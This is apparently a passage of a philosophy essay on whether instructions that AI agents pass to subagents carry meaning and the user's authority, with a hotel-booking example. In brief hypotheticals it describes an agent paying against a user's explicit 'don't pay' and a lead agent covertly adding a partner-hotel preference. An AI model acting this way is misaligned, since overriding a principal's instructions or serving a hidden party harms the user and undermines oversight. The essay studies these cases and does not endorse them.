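The philosopher Fred Dretske worried that readings like this attribute too much content. The risk is small with frogs, but an agent that interprets a person generously can overrule her. It might take "don't pay until I say so" as a wish to avoid losing money, notice that the rate is refundable and goes up at midnight, and disobey her by paying.

### Dretske's reply

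Dretske thinks that learning could give an artefact meaning of its own. He begins with a doorbell. Its ring normally indicates that someone is pressing the button, but during a short circuit it doesn't, whatever its designers intended. Dretske distinguishes what a signal actually indicates, its natural meaning, from what it is supposed to indicate, its functional meaning. Only functional meaning can be false. People decide what the signals from doorbells and coin detectors are supposed to indicate, and Dretske regards functional meaning from that source as tainted. He wants functions that nobody assigned, and he thinks an animal can acquire them by learning, because repeated encounters with its surroundings give one of its internal states the function of indicating a particular thing.

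In correspondence with Dennett, Dretske applied this to the survival robot. When it is first built, its states have only the functions its engineers gave them. After days or years of responding to its environment, some of its states could have original meaning. An artefact could therefore acquire original intentionality, but nobody could build one that had it from the start.

Fodor objected that Dretske's account requires a sharp line between the learning period, when a state is still getting its meaning, and the period afterwards, when it can be mistaken. The account also leaves no room for innate representations, which Dretske accepted, but Dennett thinks he shouldn't have. A newly hatched cuckoo rolls the other eggs out of the nest before it has had time to learn anything, and its behavior has an obvious purpose. Dennett argues that if learning can give a state a function within one lifetime,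 natural selection can do the same over the lifetime of a species. Learning also doesn't fix a state's meaning permanently, since the state can later acquire a new function, as a wrist bone did when it became the panda's thumb.

The whistle is less of a problem for a language model than for a rat. During training, developers adjust the numbers that determine a model's output. They then stop and release the model, and ordinary use doesn't change those numbers. A model can still pick up a task from examples in a prompt, so the boundary between learning and use isn't perfectly sharp. We also can't work out what a model learned just from knowing when the learning stopped.

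### Whether training counts

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can give a model's internal states meaning that doesn't depend on human interpreters. They say that to have such meaning, a state must carry information about something in the world, and training must have selected it because it carries that information.

They think text can satisfy the first condition because people who deal with the world wrote it. Most people have never been near enriched uranium either, and know about it only from what others say. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, sees a significant hurdle here. People constantly write about things that are absent, future or imaginary, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby.

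For the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière rely mainly on fine-tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. People rank a model's answers by standards such as truthfulness, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the first model so that its answers are predicted to rank highly. This process preserves internal states that help the model answer accurately, and those states thereby acquire the function of tracking the facts. The model can still often be wrong, since a state can have a function and fail to perform it.

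Coelho Mollo and Millière think, more tentatively, that predicting text may sometimes be enough. Researchers trained a model called Othello-GPT only to predict moves in records of Othello games, and it developed internal states corresponding to the position on the board. When the researchers altered those states so that one of the opponent's discs registered as the player's own, the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered position. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that most text is much messier than Othello.

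They don't claim that models understand anything. They think a model's states could represent things as some neurons in the visual cortex represent edges, without knowing about them. If so, the lead agent could have a state about St Anne's Clinic, and its message could get meaning from that state even if no person had supplied any. This would answer Searle's question about where the second message got its content, though Searle would reject the answer.

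It is less clear that Dretske could accept it. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) objects that a model gets its connection with the world from the people who rate its answers. A frog that snaps at shadows goes hungry, but a model that describes a noisy hotel as quiet loses points only if a rater disapproves. Cojocariu also holds that a real connection requires experience. Many of his opponents would dispute that, but the point about raters doesn't depend on it.

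Training with raters has the same problem as the coin detector. Raters reward what they believe to be true, which is usually but not always true. A state that survived training might therefore have the function of tracking whether a hotel is quiet, or of tracking whether a rater would accept that it is. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that the raters were applying a standard of truthfulness. But then the raters' purpose determines which function the state has, and Dretske wanted functions that didn't come from anybody's purposes.

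Human feedback can't make every function it helps to create a derived one, however. A sheepdog learns from the shepherd's praise, and nobody concludes that its perception of the sheep is derived from the shepherd. Perhaps that is because the dog had needs of its own before the shepherd trained it, whereas a model has none before its training. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adopts a more permissive view from the philosopher Nicholas Shea, on which a system's states can acquire content without biological evolution, once the system interacts with its environment, learns from feedback and develops stable patterns of success and failure.

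*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects to explanations of this kind. The objection is that selection can give a state content only if the rest of the system already uses that state to guide what it does, but this organised use is part of what an account of the first representations has to explain. If the objection works, it seems to count against the usual explanation for frogs as well as the one for language models.

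Training for truth also leaves out instructions, which make up most of the messages in a chain of agents. In an early robot system called SayCan, a language model did a job close to the lead agent's, turning requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps such as "find an apple" and "pick up the apple". Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that such steps have the direction of fit of goals, not of factual statements. The model in SayCan never learned from whether the robot succeeded.

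Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its outputs, could fill this gap. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, compares it with supervised learning, in which a system learns to match examples. Both kinds of system meet Dretske's criteria for agency, because both learn to produce particular outputs in response to particular inputs. But Butlin counts only reinforcement learners as agents, because only they learn to exploit how their outputs affect what happens next. By that standard, it matters how the lead agent came to write "8 or higher". If its training rewarded instructions that led subagents to find good hotels, the phrase plausibly has a function that no person specifically assigned to it. If the model only learned to imitate the instructions people write, the case for such a function is much weaker.

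Even a strong case would not show that the phrase means what the user meant by it. In a 2026 blog post on *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or wholly "alien", because training may lead it to track whatever matters for prediction or reward without dividing the world up as people do. The lead agent's "quiet" might then pick out hotels whose reviews tend to satisfy a checker. Its message would have a meaning that didn't depend on a reader, but a user who wanted her mother to be able to sleep could still get a noisy hotel with good reviews.

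## What a message written by a language model means

The lead agent sends the search subagent a note in ordinary English: "List hotels within 800 metres of St Anne's Clinic that guests rate 8 or higher for quiet." On Searle's account, the sentence has a meaning in English even though no speaker meant it. But *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words have a literal meaning on a given occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions, and that language models lack these intentions. If this is right, the note means nothing, even though it looks like an instruction to list hotels.

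### Who settles what "near" means

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin with ambiguous words. Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a sports bat, so they naturally assume she means that kind. If she did, she would be right. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye think most people would say she is wrong, because she was talking about an animal. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

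Words with only one dictionary meaning can raise the same problem. A five-year-old who measures 130 centimetres is tall for his age but not for a human being, and the speaker's intention usually determines which comparison counts. Similarly, a hotel can be near the clinic for someone in a taxi and far from it for someone on crutches, so "near the clinic" doesn't express a definite request until somebody settles the standard. The user can do that, at least roughly, by having a standard in mind. If the lead agent writes "find quiet hotels near the clinic" to a subagent, then on this view nothing determines how near the hotels have to be. Hattiangadi and Schoubye mention one exception in passing, for output that is "piggy-backing" on a user's prompt. The agent's "near" might inherit the user's standard that way, but they don't explain how it could without the agent intending to defer to her.

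This argument applies poorly to the note in the hotel example. The lead agent replaced "near" with "within 800 metres", which leaves almost nothing to settle, except perhaps whether to measure along the pavement. But nobody had asked for that figure. An agent's rewording can therefore make a request more definite while taking it further from anything the user had decided.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye have a more general argument for cases like this. Marks have no meaning in themselves, and infinitely many possible languages could give them one, so something has to connect a particular use of them to the conventions of English. Even within English, "There is something in the boot" can be about footwear or the back of a car, and the speaker's intention determines whether she is speaking Canadian or British English. This is convincing for "boot", because two communities use the word differently.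 It is much less obvious that "800 metres" can mean 800 metres only if somebody has chosen English over languages nobody has ever spoken.

The intentions they require are fairly modest. Sita has one if her thought about a flying mammal explains why she says "bat", even if she never reflects on what she is doing. They deny that models have even intentions this modest. A model breaks text into short pieces, called tokens, and each piece gets the same numerical code whatever it means, so the code for "bat" can't distinguish the animal from the equipment. But Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that current models only start from this code, then recompute the representation of each word in light of the words around it. "Bank" can therefore have one representation in a sentence about rivers and another in a sentence about loans.

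Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that these representations are still only about patterns in text. Whether that reply is correct depends on the dispute over training. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, training can give one of the lead agent's states the function of tracking the clinic. If that state also explains why the agent wrote "St Anne's Clinic", the agent comes close to having the modest kind of intention that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe.

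Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain why chatbot output seems meaningful. Suppose an ant crawling over sand happens to leave a trail that looks like Sita's sentence. A reader in effect pretends that a competent speaker wrote it, and so gives it what they call "ersatz" meaning. People do the same with chatbots, and often learn something by it. If someone asks whether any mammals can fly and the output mentions a bat, they are most likely to learn something by taking "bat" to mean the animal.

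This explains well why the user finds the final reply informative, but it doesn't work for messages between agents. No human reads the note to the search subagent, and on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view the subagent can't pretend anything because it has no thoughts. The note therefore lacks even ersatz meaning until an engineer opens the log, yet the subagent still finds hotels. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that training has made certain strings of marks reliably produce others. But if the subagent had returned restaurants, it would be hard to explain the mistake without mentioning what the note meant. Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues similarly that when a chatbot invents a quotation, critics can call the output false only if it means something.

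### Passing on a name

People can pass on content that they don't know. In another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples, Sita overhears the sentence about the bat without finding out which kind of bat the speaker meant. She later reports, "Someone said that a bat is stuck in the window." Hattiangadi and Schoubye think her report means whatever the first speaker intended.

Saul Kripke's *Naming and Necessity* (1980) describes how a name can pass from person to person for centuries. Somebody names a thing, and other people learn the name from them and pass it on. Each person who receives the name has to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides it would suit a pet aardvark doesn't meet that condition, so the aardvark's name doesn't refer to the emperor.

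The name "St Anne's Clinic" might have passed from the clinic's founders to a surgeon, then to the user, and then to the lead agent. None of them needed to know much about the clinic, but each person intended to use the name as the previous one had. If the lead agent can't intend anything, the chain seems to end with the user.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, show that a speaker can use a name to refer to someone while knowing very little about them. In their example, Luke has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which falsely credited him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel, even though the only substantial thing he believes about Peano is true of Gödel. His word refers to Peano because he got it from a community whose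 use of it goes back to Peano. Similarly, the lead agent may have come across the name St Anne's only in the user's message, but its lack of any experience of the clinic doesn't prevent it from using the name to refer to the clinic.

A language model's possible lack of intentions might still prevent its words from referring. Mandelkern and Linzen reject demanding versions of Kripke's requirement, because children use names successfully without ever thinking about reference or linguistic communities. They find a weaker version more plausible, on which a speaker must have some implicit intention to use words as the community does. Luke meets this condition and ants don't, but Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether language models do. Their last example is Izzy, whose only contact with the world since birth has been a screen that displays text and transmits his replies. Most people would probably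 accept that Izzy can refer to Peano, which is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy has intentions, so his case doesn't show that something without them could refer.

Whether the chain holds matters in practice. Suppose another town also has a St Anne's Clinic, and the search subagent looks for hotels there. If the name in the note refers to the clinic the user was talking about, the subagent has misinterpreted the note. If the name refers to nothing, the subagent has only produced a list the user can't use.

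The philosopher Steffen Koch tries to keep the chain intact by weakening Kripke's requirement further. According to Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Koch's proposal requires only that people who use a name not intend to use it differently from those they got it from. An agent without intentions meets this condition automatically. Green thinks the condition is too weak. If a woman who often mentions Barack Obama told us that she had never intended to refer to anyone, we would begin to doubt that she had been referring to him, although she meets Koch's condition. Green would require an intention, which could be implicit, and that leads back to the question Mandelkern and Linzen left open. But the example may not apply to machines. The woman's answer raises doubt because people who use a name normally have someone in mind, and we need not expect that of an agent.

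Green also points out that Koch's argument covers only names and words for kinds of thing. It doesn't cover words such as "not" and "all", which don't refer to anything. The instruction "Do not submit payment until the user approves" depends on "not" and "until", so a theory of names can't explain how it conveys the user's restriction.

Perhaps the developers' intentions give a language model's messages their meaning, much as a maker's intention settles what the needle of a fuel gauge means. In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, Lederman and Mahowald (2024) object that one team might build a language model as a chatbot while another builds an identical model only to measure how probable sentences are. It would be odd if a sentence had a meaning when it came from the first model but not from the second.

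### Meaning from the language

Green's own argument doesn't require a speaker to intend to refer to anything. It uses the philosopher J. L. Austin's notion of a phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a particular language with a particular grammar. Someone may know that the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog barks") consists of a noun followed by a verb without knowing what it means. If he says it while a dog is barking, he has said something true without knowing it. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would contain no words, because grammar had nothing to do with how it got there. Green thinks language models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, and concludes that their words, including words like "not", have their usual meanings.

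Green uses sensitivity to grammar only to establish that the marks are English words. Knowing that "metres" is a noun doesn't tell anyone what a metre is, but the word gets its meaning from English, just as the man's Swahili sentence gets its meaning from Swahili even though he doesn't understand it.

Stone and Stojnić argue that intentions don't fix the meanings of words even when people speak. Someone who intends to say that cats belong to the cat family may say "rats" by mistake. The sentence is then false, and would lose points in a trivia contest, even though the speaker never intended to use the word "rats". On their account, the word a person has used is the one that the process of producing speech selected from their mental vocabulary. This is usually the word they intended.

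This gives Stone and Stojnić an answer to the example of the bat in the window. They can agree that Sita said something false, because the process that produced her sentence selected the word for the animal. Her intention usually guides that process, but the selection determines which word she used. They think language models also learn to distinguish a word's senses and select among them when producing text, and they cite studies that found such distinctions inside models. If they are right, the ambiguity of "bat" doesn't show that a model's "bat" is meaningless.

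They also describe a doctor who points at Room 9 and tells a nurse that the patient there should get her medication in two hours. He is thinking of Mary and of six o'clock, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane, and his watch stopped an hour ago. If the nurse gives Jane the medication at seven, she can fairly say that she followed his instructions. The search subagent could also fairly say that it followed its instructions if it left out the silent guesthouse.

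Choosing between words does not settle what "near" and "the clinic" mean, because their meaning also depends on the context. Stone and Stojnić think that linguistic rules determine this part of the meaning too. In "Phil tickled Stanley, and Liz poked him", "him" refers to Phil if Liz was reacting to the tickling, and to Stanley if she was doing much the same as Phil. People judge "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her" to be a mistake, as if the speaker had called Reagan "her". If listeners were guessing what the speaker intended, they would easily have arrived at Thatcher, so Stone and Stojnić conclude that a rule of English forces the odd interpretation.

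If Stone and Stojnić are right, "the clinic" refers to whichever clinic is most prominent in the conversation so far. That would explain why the phrase fails when the lead agent pastes it into a prompt for a subagent that has seen none of that conversation. "Near" is harder to explain, because it is hard to see what convention could set its standard at 800 metres. Stone and Stojnić think that conventions also govern how people settle the standards for vague words, but they acknowledge that such proposals need more work.

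Grindrod reaches a similar conclusion from older theories of language. He thinks philosophers have focused too much on whether a model's internal states have meaning, when the question is whether its words do. People who use a language rely on its existing system of meanings, and a model might be able to do the same.

One of his theories comes from the philosopher Gareth Evans, who criticised Kripke's requirement. Evans's best-known example is "Madagascar", which once referred to part of the African mainland. The people who passed the name on meant to use it as others did, but through a misunderstanding it came to refer to the island. Evans later distinguished between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named and can add to what the community knows about it, while consumers depend on information from others. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle",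 but they can still use the name to refer to him. In the hotel example, guests and staff are producers of "Hotel Linden", and Grindrod would count the lead agent as a consumer.

Evans thought that speakers must intend to take part in a particular naming practice, mainly because several things can share a name. Grindrod considers a version without this requirement and suggests that later events, such as how the conversation continues, might settle which thing a name refers to. This would be awkward if there were two St Anne's Clinics, since a subagent that searched near the wrong one might make the name refer to it. It seems better to settle the reference by the user's earlier message, from which the lead agent got the name.

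Grindrod's other theory comes from Ruth Millikan, whose views on function Dennett used in discussing coin detectors. Millikan thinks that linguistic forms survive because using them benefits both speakers and hearers. The function of imperatives such as "List hotels" is to get hearers to comply, and people keep using them partly because hearers often do. A particular imperative gets its meaning from this history, whatever its producer was thinking. Grindrod argues that a language model reproduces the form partly because of its function, since training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people had for using the form. A program that only picks a likely next word based on the previous one isn't sensitive to those reasons. He admits that a model acquires this sensitivity very differently from humans, by analyzing a massive amount of past usage.

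### Libraries and photocopiers

Lederman and Mahowald examine the idea, from the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others, that language models are a cultural technology like libraries or printing presses. Such technologies pass on what people have written without having beliefs, desires or intentions. If a page comes loose from a biography of Shakespeare and blows into a malfunctioning photocopier, the copies are still about Shakespeare, although nobody meant to make them. Their meaning is derivative because it comes from the author's original words.

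The note about the 800 metres isn't a copy of an existing text, so Lederman and Mahowald have to explain how a new sentence can inherit meaning. They start with a program that copies single words at random from human writing. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they don't think the whole sentence means anything, because the words came together only by luck. Another program takes existing sentences and replaces the names. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which is false but meaningful, because the program reliably preserves the structure of the original sentences.

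They think language models preserve something less specific, which they call intelligibility. A model trained on text that people can understand produces understandable text, while one trained on gibberish would presumably produce gibberish. A new sentence can therefore inherit the meanings of its words and also whatever makes them fit together. In the lead agent's note, "metres" would get its meaning from the people who wrote the training text, and "St Anne's Clinic" from the user's message. This develops the reply Searle could have made to Horst, that a sentence can get its meaning from earlier speakers even if none of them had the thought it expresses.

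Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies have meaning, but not that a model's messages do. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If the statistical patterns in its writing were also the same, a model trained on that writing would be identical to one trained on English. They conclude that models are sensitive to patterns that accompany intelligibility, not to intelligibility itself. But a photocopier would also make the same copies in either community, so this test doesn't distinguish the two machines. They differ because a human wrote the whole sentence that the photocopier copies, while only the parts of the model's note have human originals.

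New names are a bigger problem for the library view, and Lederman and Mahowald raise it themselves. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, refer to that person by an invented name and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety and was arrested and executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. This sounds like Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name couldn't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. They also proposed a second task, in which a model would draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and then describe it using those names. They expected models to manage this but did not report a trial.

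Lederman and Mahowald's evidence is one striking output and a plausible prediction. The output shows that a model can use an invented name consistently for the same set of facts, but whether the name refers to Robespierre is a philosophical judgement. They doubt that the user's intention could explain how it refers, because the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random generator had produced the same prompt by chance. Another possibility is that the model has intentions of its own. On a view like Dennett's, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if attributing them is a good way to explain its behaviour, and Lederman and Mahowald think new names are some evidence that models meet this standard. A defender of the library view could instead deny that such names refer.

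Stone and Stojnić don't think the name requires an intention. They say that if a friend played the same game with Paul Barras in mind but mixed up the history and gave Robespierre's biography, the text would still be about Robespierre. That is debatable, since someone could equally say that the friend was talking about Barras and got the facts wrong, much as Luke did about Peano. But "Peano" had a history that could outweigh Luke's mistake, while the reference of "Marion Starlight" can depend only on the text around it and whatever its inventor had in mind, or on the text alone if the inventor had nothing in mind.

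### Shortlist B

Agents that divide up work also need names for things the user has never thought about. Suppose four hotels near the clinic have too few ratings to get a score for quiet. The lead agent saves them in a file as "shortlist B," a list the user never had in mind, and writes to another subagent, "Check shortlist B for bars that stay open late."

Any English reader can tell that "shortlist B" is a short list of candidates and probably not the only one, but English doesn't determine which hotels are on it. Kripke's chain doesn't help, because it would have to start here, and on his account somebody must introduce the name intentionally. Koch's condition might let later agents keep using the label for the same list, but it can't give the label its initial reference.

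The answer is less clear under Grindrod's distinction between producers and consumers. He thinks models are only ever consumers, because they have no direct dealings with the things that names refer to. That is reasonable for the name of a clinic, but the lead agent made this list and can open the file and add or delete hotels. By Evans's standard, the agent looks more like a producer. Stone and Stojnić would probably say that the label refers to the list that led the agent to introduce it, whether or not the agent intended anything.

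The lead agent can avoid most of the problem by defining the label. If it writes "shortlist B, the four hotels with too few ratings for a quiet score", the label is only an abbreviation, and the subagent can replace it with the description, whose words all have a history of human use. Without the definition or the file, the subagent may reasonably guess that B means second best and check the wrong hotels, even if the label was copied exactly.

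### Copied and reworded messages

Even Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that a mindless link can pass on content by copying the words, since they agree that a photocopy keeps the meaning of the original. They think the content is lost once the agent writes its own sentence. On Kripke's account, even a name that the agent copies into its new sentence loses its reference, unless the agent has the slight intention that Mandelkern and Linzen say it might have. Koch thinks names keep their reference without that intention. For Green, Grindrod, and Stone and Stojnić, whole sentences keep their content when the agent rewords them. The same is true on the library view as Lederman and Mahowald develop it, except for newly invented names.

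The more permissive theories seem closer to the truth, because people's words can have meanings that the speakers didn't intend or don't know, as in the slip about rats and the sentence in Swahili. But these theories only grant meaning to the words the agent chose. The user still didn't ask for the score of 8, whichever theory of how words get their meaning is right.

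## On whose behalf a passed-on instruction speaks

The words "Hold a room" have a meaning in English, but that meaning alone doesn't make them anyone's order. When the lead agent writes them to the booking subagent, they are the user's instruction only if something connects their force as an order to her. People routinely make this connection when they speak for one another, and philosophers have worked out in some detail how they do it.

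### What a spokesperson does

In March 2017 Donald Trump accused Barack Obama of tapping his phones. Obama's spokesman, Kevin Lewis, denied that Obama or his White House officials had ever ordered surveillance of an American citizen. The philosopher Kirk Ludwig, in *Proxy Assertion*, calls Lewis the proxy and Obama the principal, the person on whose behalf the proxy speaks. Lewis chose to utter the sentence and knew what it meant, but he wasn't vouching for it. Obama took on the same commitments as if he had said it himself, even if he was asleep when Lewis spoke.

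Richard Nixon's spokesman once said on his behalf that a certain decision had never come before Nixon. If Nixon knew that was false, he was the liar, even if the spokesman didn't believe it either. Ludwig thinks the spokesman only has to believe he is conveying what his principal wants conveyed to be sincere. Ludwig applies the same idea to questions and orders.

A spokesperson needs the principal's authorisation. The audience must also understand the practice of speaking through others and know whom the principal has chosen. Ludwig compares this to chess, where any object can be a rook as long as both players treat it as one. A spokesperson's words commit her principal because the people involved accept that they do.

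It isn't clear that a booking subagent can accept anything in this sense, because Ludwig explains acceptance by people's intentions to do something together. But he doesn't require every listener to accept the arrangement. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objected that a police department's spokeswoman would still be its spokeswoman even if sexist officers ignored her. Ludwig replied that her status depends on acceptance in the wider community that sustains the legal system. Perhaps, then, agents can speak for their user if people in general accept that they do. The analogy is loose, since the officers could have accepted the spokeswoman and a subagent may not be able to accept anything, but people do seem to be coming to accept that agents speak for their users. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a US appeals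 court reasoned in August that when a user sends Perplexity's agent to Amazon, it is the user who "accessed" Amazon's computers.

The user may not know that the lead agent has subagents. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, allows that a principal can authorise proxies who appoint further proxies. He also thinks people who join an organisation can accept its structure without knowing the details, much as they accept a contract without reading the fine print. A user who gives an errand to a product that works through subagents has plausibly authorised them in the same way.

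### From a script to one's own words

Lewis read a prepared statement, but many spokespeople answer questions in their own words. Ludwig compares them to ghostwriters. In 2015 Marie Harf of the US State Department explained on television how the Obama administration planned to defeat the Islamic State. She began by saying she thought there were a few stages. Ludwig says a reporter could fairly write that the administration had a plan in several stages, but not that the administration had made a claim about what Harf thought.

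The gist is therefore attributed to the principal, along with whatever follows straightforwardly from what he meant to convey. He can disavow anything that goes beyond the spokesperson's authority and any detail more specific than he intended. If he supplied a script, he can disavow any departure from it.

The lead agent does some of each. "Do not submit payment until the user approves" is close to a script. The agent changes "I" to "the user", as any spokesperson must. If Lewis had said "neither I nor any official under me", he would have been talking about himself.

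The instruction "Reserve one room at the Hotel Linden" is less like the script. Ludwig imagines giving someone a power of attorney to manage his investments. He counts as buying the shares she picks, but doesn't intentionally buy those particular shares. Similarly, the user reserves a room at the Linden through her agents, though she intended only to reserve one at a quiet hotel near the clinic.

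The score of 8 is more definite than anything the user intended, so she can disavow it. She could also endorse it afterwards, which Ludwig describes as standing behind the words without pretending to have intended them all along. He adds that a principal's silence may count as endorsement if the principal clearly knows what the spokesperson said and has had a chance to object. The user never sees the message about the 8, so her silence doesn't endorse it.

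She could have given the agent more authority. Ludwig mentions proxies who can make policy for the group they represent and commit it to things it never intended. If she had written "use your own judgement about what's quiet enough", she might still think 8 was a poor choice, but she couldn't say the agent lacked the authority to make it.

### Machines as proxies

Nickel (2013), in *Artificial Speech and Its Authors*, applied the idea of a proxy to machines before today's language models existed. He was thinking of programs that write driving directions or summarise a patient's condition for a doctor. Google Maps could give directions from Amsterdam to Irkutsk although perhaps no human had ever considered that route, so Nickel concludes that the content of the directions comes from the machine. But he thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for a promise or an assertion, so the force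 of the directions must come from a person or company, or from nobody.

Nickel's model is a father, Bart, who sends his eight-year-old daughter Lisa to buy whole wheat flour. Bart doesn't know the price or remember the brands, so he leaves the details to her. She has to speak well enough to handle the purchase, but Bart is the one to ask why they bought whole wheat flour. Nickel treats translation and summarising programs differently, as media that convey messages without adding inferences. By his standard, a lead agent that pastes in the user's words is a medium, but one that writes "8 or higher" is more like Lisa.

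Dividing the work this way is useful, but an order's force can't be separated completely from its content, because an order is always an order to do something. If Lisa comes home with rye flour, Bart's authority doesn't make rye what he asked for. So the lead agent's note gets its force from the user only as far as its content stays within what she asked for or the discretion she gave.

Green and Michel (2022), in *What Might Machines Mean?*, try to set that limit using the principal's existing commitments. A state that taxes income at 6 per cent is committed to demanding $3,000 from someone who earns $50,000, even before anyone works out the sum. A tax collector who writes to demand it carries out the state's commitment. Green and Michel argue that the collector can do this without the elaborate intentions about the reader's state of mind that many theories of speech acts require.

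They require a machine proxy to have objectives, but not intentions. An objective, in their sense, is a state that represents how the world should be and guides what the system does. It needn't be conscious. They imagine a machine called Traffic I, which photographs speeding cars and posts fines. It conveys information, but they doubt that it asserts anything, because it has no objectives. They also imagine RobotCop, which patrols the motorway, questions drivers about their circumstances and chooses between a warning and a fine of up to 20 euros. They think RobotCop can assert and warn on behalf of the police department.

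Their formal argument doesn't quite fit these examples. They argue that any machine performs speech acts if it signals in words as a proxy and stays within its principal's commitments. They use Traffic I to show that some machines meet both conditions, which implies that Traffic I performs speech acts after all. The obvious repair is to add having objectives as a third condition. But then the lead agent gives orders only if it has objectives, and Searle would say it merely behaves as if it does.

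The tax example also shows why the score of 8 is a problem. The rate and the income determine the tax, but nothing in "quiet" determines a score. RobotCop's fines are a closer comparison, since no rule settles whether a driver should pay 10 euros or 15. But the police department set the range of fines in advance, which the user did not do for the score.

### Conduits and spokespeople

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, deny that current language models can assert anything in their own right. They accept that fine-tuning can give a model's sentences the function of describing the world, but they think asserters must also be open to sanctions, because assertion is a social practice governed by norms. According to Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, this requires that listeners keep track of the speaker's credibility, that the speaker is sensitive to this tracking,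 and that losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

Butlin and Viebahn think some chatbots meet the first two conditions but not the third. They describe a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, it cleans and recalibrates itself, so it responds to criticism, but losing people's trust doesn't harm it. Between agents, even the first condition can fail, because a new subagent can't remember that the lead agent misled another subagent last week.

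Acting as a proxy for a principal who can bear the sanctions doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because some proxies make assertions of their own. Butlin and Viebahn distinguish between someone who reads out a script, who is at most a conduit for the principal's assertion, and someone who interprets the principal more freely. The interpreter makes her own assertions about what the principal believes, and listeners can sanction her if they are unwarranted. If the same goes for instructions, then "8 or higher" implies a claim about what the user wants, which the lead agent can't make on this view.

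Williams and Bayne turn this into a dilemma. If chatbots are mere conduits, the theory leaves out how much they contribute. According to Williams and Bayne, the philosopher Arora's version accepts this option and also counts talking clocks and thermometers as proxies. If chatbots are freer proxies, they need the capacities that the theory was supposed to let them do without. Williams and Bayne also object that an ordinary chatbot often has no clear principal, because an algorithm generates its answers without direct human involvement. They suggest that chatbots are "proto-asserters", comparable to a toddler who answers "zoo!" when someone asks what she did today. The toddler has only some of what assertion requires, and some of that only in part.

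The objection about principals is much weaker in the hotel case. Someone who tells an agent to hold a room has given it an errand, and the agent's instructions serve that errand, whereas someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of Chad hasn't authorised it to speak for her. But there may still be a second principal. Nickel imagines a coffee retailer paying engineers to make a navigation system send drivers past its shops. If a hotel chain had a similar deal with the agent's developer, the lead agent might add "prefer partner hotels" to its note. It would be giving that instruction on the company's behalf, but a subagent couldn't tell it apart from the user's requirements.

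An explicit task doesn't remove the dilemma, but it separates the lead agent's messages into two kinds. Treating the lead agent as a conduit is enough to account for the ban on payment, because the user had already given that order, but it isn't enough to account for the 8. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* argues more generally that proxy accounts can't settle who owes what to the person a machine addresses.

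### PROXY and PROXY-WEAK

Engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models, when they designed programs that passed requests to other programs. In *A Formal Semantics for Proxy Communicative Acts*, Huber, Kumar and colleagues (2001) defined two ways of asking a middle agent to pass something on, each binding that agent to a different degree. Their *Support for Groups Within A Formal Semantics for Proxy Communicative Acts* extended the definitions to groups of agents.

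Let α be the original sender, γ the middle agent, δ the final recipient, S a speech act such as an order, and c a condition. The expression "c?;" means "check that c holds, then". Without the terms for bystanders, timing and the sender's further goals, the definitions are:

PROXY(α, γ, δ, c, S) ≡ REQUEST(α, γ, [c?; S(γ, δ)])

PROXY-WEAK(α, γ, δ, c, S) ≡ REQUEST(α, γ, [c?; INFORM(γ, δ, HAPPENING(S(α, δ)))])

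In a PROXY, the sender (α) asks the middle agent (γ) to perform the speech act S, whereas in a PROXY-WEAK, α asks γ to inform the recipient that α is performing S.

For example, Nixon wanted to fire Archibald Cox, the Watergate special prosecutor. He asked the Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to do it and take responsibility, which would have been a PROXY. Richardson resigned instead. Under a PROXY-WEAK, he would only have had to tell Cox, "Nixon hereby fires you."

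Huber and colleagues first try a simpler definition, on which Richardson would say, "Nixon wants me to fire you." They reject it because Cox would still have his job. The sentence also misstates what Nixon wants, since in a PROXY-WEAK he wants Richardson to deliver a message, not to fire anyone. With "hereby", Nixon's request and Richardson's announcement together make up the firing. This helps explain how the booking subagent, discussed earlier, could tell an order from a report of one. "The user hereby tells you not to pay" is a report that completes the order it describes, if the subagent trusts the lead agent.

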